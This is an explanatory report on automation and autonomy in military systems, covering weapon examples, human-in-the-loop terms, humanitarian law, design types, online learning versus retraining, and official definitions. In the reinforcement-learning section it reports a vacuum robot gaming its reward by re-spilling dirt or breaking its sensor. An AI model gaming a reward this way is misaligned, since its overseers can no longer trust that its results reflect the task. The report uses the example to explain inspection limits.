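# Automation and Autonomy in Military Systems: Learning, Adaptation and Human Agency

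## What automation and autonomy mean in military systems

Armed forces use many machines that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, from sea mines to uncrewed aircraft. An automated system carries out responses that people wrote in advance, in the form "if this, do that". An autonomous system works out possible courses of action towards a goal and selects one, without a person choosing each step. Many weapons combine the two. The subject is now central to defence planning. In autumn 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since set deadlines for it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that governments and experts still disagree about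 what counts as an autonomous weapon. Philosophers also use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense than engineers do.

Two uncrewed aircraft are each sent to photograph a bridge and return. One has a list of coordinates and a few rules, which are to fly to each point in order, take the picture at the fifth, and turn back if the fuel falls below a third. The other has the goal, a map, and limits on height, fuel and airspace. Its software works out several routes, estimates the drawbacks of each, and flies the best one. In clear weather both aircraft may fly the same route. If there is a storm over the third point, the rule-following aircraft flies into it unless somebody wrote a rule about storms, while the planning aircraft computes a way round, perhaps one that nobody at the base had considered.

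*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), describes this as the difference between reactive and deliberative control. A reactive system maps each situation directly to an action. A deliberative system has a model of the world and a numerical measure of success, and it compares the likely consequences of several actions before taking one. This gives it some ability to handle cases its designers did not foresee, though people still supply the goal, the model and the limits. Labels are a poor guide to how autonomous a system is. The survey found that most military systems reputed to have "autonomous navigation" simply followed coordinates that an operator had typed in.

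### Three questions to keep apart

People often conflate three questions about military autonomy: whether a system acts without a person, whether it chooses its own means, and whether it learns.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Planning software that drafts six ways to move a brigade across a river chooses means, but it cannot act, because a commander has to adopt one of the plans. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that Boulanin and Verbruggen use as an example, acts without a person once a pilot has launched it and computes its own quickest and most economical path. However, someone else picks its target, and it learns nothing in flight. A simple alarm-and-fire device acts alone but does not choose or learn anything.

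Some military systems learn only before they enter service. Engineers train a model on a fixed set of data and then freeze its parameters. Other systems continue to learn in the field. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, reserves the word "adaptation" for this continued learning, and points out that a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one engineers tested. Adjustment is a change made by the operator, as when the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery switches it between manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic modes. A weapon can therefore have several modes, or contain a model trained extensively in a laboratory, without being adaptive.

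### The stages of an attack

An attack on a single target has six stages. The attacker finds an object by searching an area until a sensor registers it, then identifies it as, for example, a missile, a tank or a fishing boat. The attacker tracks the object's position and movement and selects it as the target, sometimes ahead of other candidates. The last two stages are to engage the target, by firing at it or flying into it, and to assess the result to decide whether to strike again. Armed forces divide this same work into slightly different stages.

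Machines can take over any of these stages, or work outside the attack itself, such as navigation, and leave the rest to people. A drone may fly itself for an hour to a stretch of road, where a soldier watching its camera picks out the lorry to hit. If jamming then cuts the video link, the software may steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each function is autonomous than whether the drone as a whole is.

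In Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 data on 381 armed and unarmed military systems, autonomous movement was far more common than autonomous attack. Of these systems, 277 could direct some of their own movement, while 154 used autonomy for any part of targeting. Of those 154, 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement, and 50 used target recognition only to help an operator who kept the decision to fire. Public information was inconclusive for another 31. The counts are old and rely on open sources, so they do not measure today's arsenals. UNIDIR expects governments to care little about whether a weapon can navigate by itself and a great deal about how it selects and engages targets, which diplomats call the "critical functions".

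### The landmine and the Phalanx gun

A landmine is one of the simplest examples of an automated weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe its logic as a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the plate lies between two set values. A soldier, a farmer or a heavy enough animal can set it off. People choose the trigger weight and where and when to lay the mine, but no human controls the moment of the explosion, so some participants in the international debate call it autonomous. Under the usage adopted here, it is automated because it does not choose means or learn. US policy on autonomous weapons excludes mines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

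The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) reports that the gun was first installed in 1980, aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea, and that it carries out every step on its own, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed.

The gun's sensors collect a narrow range of information. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems (2024), which builds the gun, lists one radar for searching and one for tracking, both using short wavelengths that suit precise measurement at close range. The current version, Block 1B, adds an electro-optical sensor, in effect a stabilised camera, so that the gun can also be used against small fast boats, helicopters and drones. For each object on the radar, the computer checks a few measurements rather than assessing the battle as a whole. Boulanin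 and Verbruggen list these checks as whether the object is getting closer, whether its present path will take it into the ship, and how fast it is moving. An object qualifies as a target if it is on course to hit the ship and its speed lies within a set band. Where several objects qualify, guns of this kind generally engage the most imminent threat first.

People make the remaining decisions beforehand. Engineers wrote the criteria, the crew can change the speed limits by hand, and somebody has to put the gun into automatic mode. RTX, the manufacturer, says on its page *Last line of defense* that the control stations on Block 1B also let operators track and identify a target visually before the gun engages it. Many larger air-defence systems also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Most close-in guns lack this safeguard, so the speed limits and the crew's judgement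 about when to switch on automatic mode matter more.

In automatic mode, the Phalanx acts without a person but follows a fixed procedure at high speed. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds. British military doctrine that has since been withdrawn classed it as "automated", according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a UK parliamentary committee. It would count as autonomous, however, under a definition that requires only that a weapon select and engage targets without further human action. The dispute is over what "autonomous" should mean, not over what the gun does.

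### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature describes the human role in terms of a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's input to complete the task. With a human on the loop, the system can complete the task alone while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system continues without further human action, and in the stricter usage nobody can intervene.

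The Congressional Research Service matches the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to the categories in US policy. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. A human-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. The human is out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator intervention.

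The loop phrases are useful but easy to read too much into. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person identified the target, even though nobody may be able to recall the missile after launch. The Phalanx can move from one category to another when its crew turns a switch. The phrase "on the loop" also doesn't specify how much the supervisor can do in the seconds available. Watts reports that some air-defence crews, as their work changed from controlling to supervising, lost track of how the system was making its targeting decisions. The main limitation is that the loop terms cover only whether a system acts without a person, so a landmine and a drone that plans its own search can both be classed as having a human out of the loop.

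### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever mix of people and machines carries it out. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture). Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage are different kinds of things, and the same expected harm may be lawful against one objective and unlawful against another. Precaution requires constant care to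 spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Traditional target-recognition software cannot make these assessments. Boulanin and Verbruggen grant that it applies distinction crudely, because it ignores anything that does not match its target type. But a match with "tank" does not show whether the crew is climbing out with its hands up or whether there is a school behind the tank. The one exception they knew of in 2017 was the SGR-A1, a since-retired South Korean sentry robot that could detect raised arms as a sign of surrender. They described an open dispute over whether anyone could or should express proportionality and precaution in terms a computer can work with.

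With automated weapons, people have to make the legal judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and against what the machine may fire. At sea, for example, the Phalanx can fire on fast boats as well as missiles. Its land-based relative, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this restriction mainly to the greater danger on land of hitting the wrong thing. It also reduces the software's role in distinguishing military targets from civilian people and objects.

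### From pre-set mechanisms to planning software

The earliest automatic weapons needed no computer. The rule for when a mine or tripwire charge explodes is built into a spring, a fuse or a pressure plate. Such devices are still widely used in 2026, notably in Ukraine.

During the Second World War, Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined radar with a computing gun director to produce the Mark 56, which Boulanin and Verbruggen describe as the first automatic air-defence system. Radars and computers have improved greatly since, but the principle has changed little. In the 1970s engineers brought signature matching to target recognition more generally. The software checks whether a sensor reading matches a stored template, such as the height and shape of a tank or the sound of a submarine. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s,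 extended automatic attack beyond self-defence. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that searches an area for enemy radars and flies into them. Signature matching is routine in 2026. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences in 2017. The Phalanx, the most numerous gun of its type in the world according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, is in service across the US Navy's surface combatants and in many other fleets.

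Trained image recognition replaces the hand-written template with patterns that software extracts from many example pictures. In 2017 its use for targeting was still experimental, partly because suitable training data was lacking and partly because nobody could confidently predict how a trained model would respond to something unfamiliar. The war in Ukraine quickly changed that. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both Russia and Ukraine now field drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units fly one AI-powered model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. McAuliffe cautions that drones that select and engage targets without human intervention do not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thinks it plausible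 that they will within a few years.

Planning and decision software need not be attached to a weapon. UNIDIR calls this autonomy "at rest" and gives as examples programs that propose sets of targets, estimate proportionality or simulate possible courses of action before a commander chooses one. It is hard to establish how many headquarters rely on such programs in 2026, because software is much less visible than a drone. Ukraine, at least, uses AI for a wide range of battlefield functions. A senior Ukrainian official quoted in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) expects the separate systems to merge over the coming years into unified networks that speed up decisions.

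## Finding out how a system chooses its action

How a drone chooses its actions matters to anyone who has to approve it, because the method determines how much of the drone's later behaviour an inspector can predict from its code. Five designs cover most military systems: fixed rules, trained classifiers, planners, policies learned by trial and error, and agents built on language models.

Many products combine several of these methods. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Trained models pick out vehicles and buildings in the images. According to Palantir, users set the rules that determine when the platform sends a notification. An inspector has to examine each of these functions separately.

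### Fixed rules

A fixed rule maps an input *x* to an action *a*, so that *a* = *r*(*x*), and people have written the whole of *r*. For example, a drone's rule might be to climb to 200 metres and fly home if the radio link has been silent for 30 seconds. The machine only checks whether the condition holds.

An inspector can read the code to find out what the drone will do in every case the rules cover. This gets harder as the rules multiply and interact. Wood and colleagues note that military decision-support systems of the 1970s already relied on intricate decision trees, and that developers gradually added more specialist knowledge to them.

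Rules can also tell a system to choose at random. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that it does not repeat a failed move for ever. The inspector can read the possible actions from the code but cannot tell which one will come next. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that designers rarely use such methods where a failure could kill someone.

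### Trained classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "lorry" and "tractor". People collect example pictures, label them, and choose a type of network and a training procedure, but nobody writes down what distinguishes a lorry from a tractor. Training changes the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match most of the labels. In use, the network computes a score *p* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the picture and *θ* is the set of parameters. People also choose a threshold *t*, and the system reports a lorry whenever *p* is at least *t*.

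Although the threshold is easy to find in the code, people can easily misjudge its effect. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 a classifier reports 80 per cent of lorries and mistakes 2 per cent of tractors for lorries. On a road with 10 lorries and 1,000 tractors, it would report 8 lorries correctly and 20 tractors wrongly, so about 70 per cent of its reports would be false. A lower threshold would catch more lorries but produce more false reports.

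Ukraine's Zvook network, which uses microphones to detect aircraft and missiles, is an example of this in service. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the software first separates possible aerial threats from sounds such as cars, birds and people, then sorts the threats into types such as helicopters, cruise missiles and drones with petrol engines. The study gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. This could mean the share of alerts that were false or the share of harmless sounds that triggered an alert, and the two can differ widely, as the tractor example shows.

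An inspector can learn very little from the parameters, and learns more from the labelled examples and test results than from the code. However, a high score does not guarantee that the software will identify images correctly. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite one experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and the software relabelled it as a library. In another, software assigned images that people found meaningless to familiar categories with over 99 per cent confidence. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) considers this prohibition especially relevant to autonomous weapons that work in opaque ways, for instance through machine learning.

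A classifier produces only a label. In many systems, a fixed rule then assigns an action to that label, such as "if lorry, alert the operator". Such a system has learned to recognise things but does not choose its own means.

### Planners

A planner uses the deliberative control described earlier. People write the model of the world, the available actions, the limits and a scoring function, and the machine picks the plan with the highest expected score. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In notation, the planner picks the plan *a* that maximizes E[*S*(*a*)], where *S* is the score.

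The scores depend on human judgements, even when they look technical. For a robot that has to pick up an object, Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest a score of 1 for success, 0 for failure and perhaps 0.5 if the robot lifts the object and then drops it. Somebody had to decide that dropping the object is half as good as holding on to it, which seems too generous if the object is a glass of water. This problem grows when a system has several aims. UNIDIR warns that a designer may program a weapon with three conflicting objectives to take their mathematical average, which is simple to compute but may give a worse overall result than favouring one of them.

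An inspector can read a planner's goal, weights and limits. The chosen plan depends on the situation, so it is not in the code, but the inspector can run the planner on a described situation and compare the scores of the chosen and rejected plans. This is a considerable advantage over a trained network. Inspecting a planner this way has two main weaknesses. Any model of the world is a simplification, so a situation missing from the model will produce a score that looks reliable but is based on a wrong prediction. And because a large problem has too many combinations to check, some planners search a random selection of them and may return different plans for the same problem.

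### Policies learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, people write a reward function, which gives points for desirable results, and usually a simulator to train the software in. The software tries actions over many runs, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. The result is a policy, *a* = *π*(*s*; *θ*), which maps a situation *s* to an action *a* using the parameters *θ* set in training.

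In use, a policy of this kind often passes the sensor readings through the network and outputs an action without comparing any plans, even though its behaviour may look like careful planning. Some versions estimate a value for each available action. An inspector can examine these estimates, but they also come from the trained parameters.

An inspector can read the reward function and still be badly misled about how the system will act. UNIDIR describes an autonomous vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt. It may learn to tip the same dirt out and vacuum it up again, because this earns reward faster than cleaning the room. If the reward depends on seeing no dirt, it may learn to break its own sensor. The reward function would look sensible in both cases. A planner with the same reward function could make the same mistake, but its predicted steps would include tipping out the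 dirt. With a learned policy, people usually have to watch the machine to discover the behaviour.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly to reach a goal. For military planning, the program might give the model a commander's aim, intelligence reports and access to tools such as a map or a fuel calculator. The model drafts a course of action, the program gives it the tools' results or an officer's comments, and the model revises the draft.

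People write the instructions, tool list, permissions and stopping conditions, and the machine works out the plan, often including which options to consider and what to assume about the enemy. There may be no scoring formula. An agent told to "minimise risk to civilians while keeping up the pace" has two goals and no stated rule for trading one off against the other. The balance it strikes depends on the wording of the instruction and on parameters that nobody can interpret.

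An inspector can read a language-model agent's instructions, its permissions and a full transcript of its drafts, which seems to be much more than they can read in a learned policy. But if the agent writes that it rejected a northern route because of a bridge, that explanation is itself generated text and may not match the computation that produced the plan. Many language models also choose words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different plans. Developers can reduce these problems by having the model draft the plan and ordinary software check its distances, fuel and timing.

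### A drone loses its radio link

An unarmed reconnaissance drone is flying to photograph a damaged dam when jamming cuts its radio link. An automated version follows a single rule and always returns to base, whether the dam is two minutes away or fifty.

A version with a planner considers returning, continuing along its original path, or taking a detour round the area where the jamming started. The software scores each plan as *V* − 20*p*, where *V* is the mission value, or how useful the flight would be, and *p* is the estimated chance of losing the drone. The weight of 20 means that losing the drone counts as much as losing 20 points of mission value, which is twice what the best photographs are worth.

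| Plan | Mission value | Estimated chance of loss | Score with weight 20 | Score with weight 5 | Score with weight 20 after the detour's estimate rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0.02 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Continue | 10 | 0.40 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Detour | 7 | 0.10 | 5 | 6.5 | −1 |

With a weight of 20, the detour scores highest and the drone takes it. If a commander who has plenty of spare drones lowers the weight to 5, the original path scores highest, by 8 points to 6.5, and the drone stays on it. The map, the jamming and the software's estimates are the same in both cases.

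The formula is visible, so an inspector can calculate the weights at which the drone's choice changes. Continuing and detouring score the same when 10 − 0.4*w* = 7 − 0.1*w*, which gives a weight *w* of 10. The drone continues below 10, takes the detour between 10 and 87.5, and returns above 87.5. Weights of 15 and 80 therefore produce the same flight in this situation, although someone who thinks of the weight as a "caution" dial might expect them to produce different behaviour.

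Suppose the weight is 20 again and the software updates its estimates from the fleet's flight records. Several drones fail to return from the detour, and the estimated chance of loss rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The detour's score falls to −1, below the score of 2 for continuing, so the drone continues. No one has changed the code or the settings. The drone's choice changed when the estimate passed 0.25, and the people in charge may not have been alerted.

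The new estimate may also be wrong. If the software divides losses by flights, two losses in the first five flights are enough to produce an estimate of 0.40. Even if the true risk were still 0.10, at least two losses in five flights would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

An inspector should also catch a flaw in the formula, which counts the full value of the photographs even if the drone is lost. That is reasonable while the radio works, since the drone can send pictures as it flies, but here the link is down and a lost drone delivers nothing. A better formula would multiply the mission value by the chance of survival, (1 − *p*)*V* − 20*p*. With the original estimates, the detour still scores highest, at 4.3. Once the detour's estimated chance of loss has risen to 0.40, however, continuing scores −2, the detour scores −3.8, and the best plan is to return, at −0.4. The drone therefore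 flew on partly because of what it had learned and partly because its formula was written for a drone with a working radio.

### Adaptation and adjustment

Two different events made the drone continue. Lowering the weight was an adjustment, because a person changed a setting. The rise in the estimated loss was adaptation, because the software changed its own later behaviour by processing new data. An observer watching the drone would see the same flight in both cases and need its records to tell adjustment from adaptation.

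The difference between adjustment and adaptation matters for both responsibility and testing. A particular person makes an adjustment at a particular time, usually for a reason. Adaptation may involve only a series of small updates, each of them harmless. People chose to let the software update itself and chose the data it would use, but none of them chose the new behaviour.

The word "adaptive" is a poor guide to how a system chooses its action, because it is used in several ways. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes autonomous weapons in general as able to sense and adapt to their surroundings, meaning that they change course when circumstances change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses "adaptivity" to cover shifts in behaviour in response to new inputs.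 Both descriptions could fit a machine that has not learned anything since it was manufactured.

### Frozen models, retraining and online learning

A model whose parameters are frozen can still respond to new situations. Suppose the drone's estimates of loss come from a frozen network that takes in weather, terrain and radar signals. On a quiet day, the network estimates a 0.10 chance of loss on the detour. If the drone detects an unfamiliar radar beside the detour, the estimate may rise to 0.40, and the drone stays on its original path. The drone has responded to the radar without learning, so the network would still estimate 0.10 if given the quiet day's readings again.

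With online learning, the parameters keep changing while the system is in use. After a few bad flights, the quiet day's readings may themselves produce 0.40. An assessor can test for learning by recording a set of inputs, replaying them after a month of service and comparing the outputs. If the software makes random choices, the assessor has to compare many runs. Before the replay, the assessor also has to restore any stored information that affects the choice, such as a map or a log of past flights, to its original state. Otherwise the test cannot separate the effects of new learning from those of new data.

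Critics of military AI sometimes miss the distinction between models that keep learning after deployment and models that are frozen. GIGA, a German institute for global and area studies, writes that machine-learning systems "evolve unpredictably during deployment", which makes legal reviews before deployment meaningless. This is a serious objection to online learning, but it does not apply to a frozen model, which does not change after the review. Reviewers may still have examined a frozen model under the wrong conditions.

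A model with frozen parameters can become less accurate as the world changes. In 2022, a Ukrainian team called Avengers trained models to track Russian vehicles using footage from fixed cameras along main roads. According to CSIS, the models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and vehicles stopped moving freely. The team then had to work with drone footage, in which angles, picture quality and the size of objects varied. Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* treats such mismatches as normal in defence, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading, and concludes that models need regular updates.

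Those updates usually come through retraining between missions. Engineers collect new data, train a new version away from the battlefield, and load it onto the system. Unlike in online learning, each version stays frozen while it is in use. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, then upgrades all the listening stations remotely. A person can test the new version before it goes out and keep the old one in case the new one is worse.

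Manufacturers' descriptions can blur the difference between a system that learns during use and one that people retrain. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) states that Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, "learns from every mission" and gets smarter continually, but the process it describes is retraining. The Navy downloads mission data and sends it to a company centre, where specialists process it with AI tools and update a file of weights, the numbers the ship's software uses for tasks such as separating real threats from other radar tracks. This used to take weeks by hand and now takes hours. The company adds that it has automated its testing, so it is unclear how much a person still checks before a new file reaches a ship.

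Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to move the processing on board so that Aegis can update itself in almost real time. At that speed, Aegis would be a retrained system with a short cycle if somebody had to approve each new file before it went live, and an online learning system if files went live automatically.

The word "frozen" can mislead too. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a robot design in which the main network stays fixed but a second layer stores new experiences after deployment. When the robot succeeds in a case slightly outside its training, the software can save that case on the robot, without an operator labelling it, and use it later. The design limits this to kinds of skill the robot already has. The developer could truthfully call the main network frozen even though the robot still learns in the field. This is a research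 design, not a weapon in service, but the same problem could arise with a language-model agent that keeps notes from one task to the next.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends continued monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful version control for any system that learns after delivery, whether by retraining or online. When a system is retrained, each new version can be tested. Online learning provides no such set point for testing, so somebody has to decide before the system enters service how much change is too much.

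### Which designs armed forces have fielded

Since 2017, machine learning has moved from experiments into weapons in service. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is easiest to add to a drone when developers train a model for one predictable task, such as recognising an image, navigating without GPS or homing in on a target. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Russia's Lancet, an expendable attack drone, uses smuggled NVIDIA computing modules for autonomous targeting.

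Ukrainian developers favour small models. According to CSIS's account of early 2025, a model trained on a small, specialised dataset runs on a cheap chip and is quick to retrain. Several specialised models also proved much more accurate than a single large one at analysing drone footage. The training takes place away from the drone. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in September that British companies would gain access to Ukrainian battlefield data for developing AI drones.

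Most of this is trained recognition and tracking combined with conventional guidance. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that lock on to a target and then fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current state "task-level autonomy". As this report uses the terms, many of these drones are automated systems with learned perception. They recognise objects without relying on rules written by programmers, but they do not compare different ways of carrying out the mission.

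Armed forces have long used planning software to support decisions, and Wood and colleagues describe systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander. The public evidence for language models is weaker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the US company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's armed forces, as demonstrated but not deployed. Their list uses public information up to 2024, so either may have entered service since. Wood and colleagues, writing in February 2026, say only that vendors advertise language models for briefings and draft reports, which does not show that the models do this well. Pilot software trained by machine learning has flown in trials, but there is little public evidence that any armed force relies on it in combat.

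There is even less evidence of online learning in weapons. CEPA, writing soon after the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, found no evidence of "self-learning" fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The reports from Ukraine and Lockheed Martin's account of Aegis both describe retraining. This is reasonable evidence about common practice, but it cannot rule out exceptions, because a weapon that updates its own parameters looks no different from outside from one that does not. Retraining cycles are getting shorter and the tasks wider. NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

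### Questions for the developer

An assessor should ask these questions about each function of the system, because the answers for navigation may differ from those for target recognition.

- Which of the five designs produces the output, and where does one design pass its result to another?
- Which goals, weights, thresholds and limits did people set? Who can change them in the field, and does the system record the change?
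- At what values does the choice flip? For a planner, the developer should be able to calculate this for typical situations. For a trained network, it takes experiments.
- Does the scoring or reward function still make sense when something has failed, such as the radio link or a sensor?
- Which data or simulator did the developer use for training, who labelled the examples, and which conditions are missing?
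- What does the system log besides its final output? A planner can keep the rejected plans and their scores. If an agent's written explanation is the only record, what independent evidence shows why it chose the plan?
- What can change after delivery? The answer should cover parameters, stored cases, maps, risk estimates and instructions, and state which of them can change without a person's approval.
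- If the assessor replays last month's inputs, do last month's outputs come back? If not, is the cause randomness, new stored data or learning?
- Who approves a retrained version, which tests must it pass, and how quickly can a crew go back to the previous one?
- What does the system do when an input resembles nothing in its training, or when no plan satisfies all the limits?

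## Choosing a definition of an autonomous system

Official definitions of autonomy use different criteria, so an assessor may know exactly how a weapon chooses its actions and still be unsure whether to call it autonomous. Capability definitions depend on what the machine can work out for itself, while functional definitions depend on what the operator no longer has to do once the weapon is switched on. The same weapon can therefore be autonomous under one definition and not under the other. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, is an automated system under the best-known capability definition but an autonomous weapon system under the wording of US policy.

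The choice of definition can determine whether a weapon needs special approval, or what a software company has ruled out when its contract forbids use in "fully autonomous" weapons.

### Capability definitions

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in 2016. Under the study's definition, an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to achieve goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows prescriptive rules and cannot deviate from them is automated.

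The definition is demanding because a system must compose courses of action as well as select among them. A drone that picks one of five stored escape manoeuvres only selects, since its designers composed all five, whereas a drone that builds a new route from a map and a list of hazards composes and selects. Software that only gives advice can also qualify, because the definition does not mention weapons and the Defense Science Board describes autonomy as a feature of products ranging from expert advisory systems to self-driving vehicles.

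British doctrine used a stricter definition. Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2017 and later withdrew, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. It would choose among alternatives without depending on human oversight, though people might still oversee it. A 2011 note had gone further, requiring the same level of situational understanding as a human.

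Suppose a commander orders a system to keep a bridge open until a convoy has crossed. Planning software can maximize a score that somebody wrote to represent this order. An officer who understood the intent would also realize that the bridge no longer matters if the convoy has taken another road. The doctrine gave no test for distinguishing such understanding from a well-written score. This hardly mattered in 2017, because no military machine came close to understanding intent. It matters now because language-model agents accept orders in ordinary language and often respond sensibly to the purpose behind them. People will argue for years over whether this is understanding, so understanding is a poor basis for deciding which rules apply to a weapon.

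China's criteria mix capability with the human role. Its 2018 working paper for the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a payload and means sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- impossibility of termination once the device has started;
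- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

A second Chinese paper, from 2022, kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a class of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control and can be suspended at any time.

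On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so the category is very small. A weapon that kills regardless of its target already breaks the rule of distinction, so banning such weapons would add little to existing law. The two classes also leave a large gap. For example, a munition that does not learn and that its crew cannot recall fits neither class.

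### Functional definitions

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition does not depend on whether the weapon can plan, learn or understand. The directive's glossary treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, whereas Tan presents them as the middle of three levels of autonomy in the US scheme.

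A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, provided that the operator decides what to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles can also be semi-autonomous, depending partly on how a unit uses them. They qualify if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

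The classification then depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The directive gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It states that a general class of targets, or a specific model of tank, does not qualify. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against four tanks that a scout has just seen at a crossroads, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of that model in the valley.

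The wording also contains a small mismatch, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* act alone but a semi-autonomous weapon as one that people *intend* to use only on selected targets. Some products fit both descriptions. Tan discusses the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage. The directive partly deals with such cases elsewhere, through a criterion based on whether a weapon has any mode intended for autonomous use. An assessor therefore has to find out which modes exist and who can unlock them.

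The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar but broader definition, which covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC's 2021 position explains that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when that information matches a general target profile. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This explanation is useful because an assessor can more easily establish what an operator knew at launch than whether a machine "selected" something.

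The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The US directive explicitly excludes mines, along with unguided munitions, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

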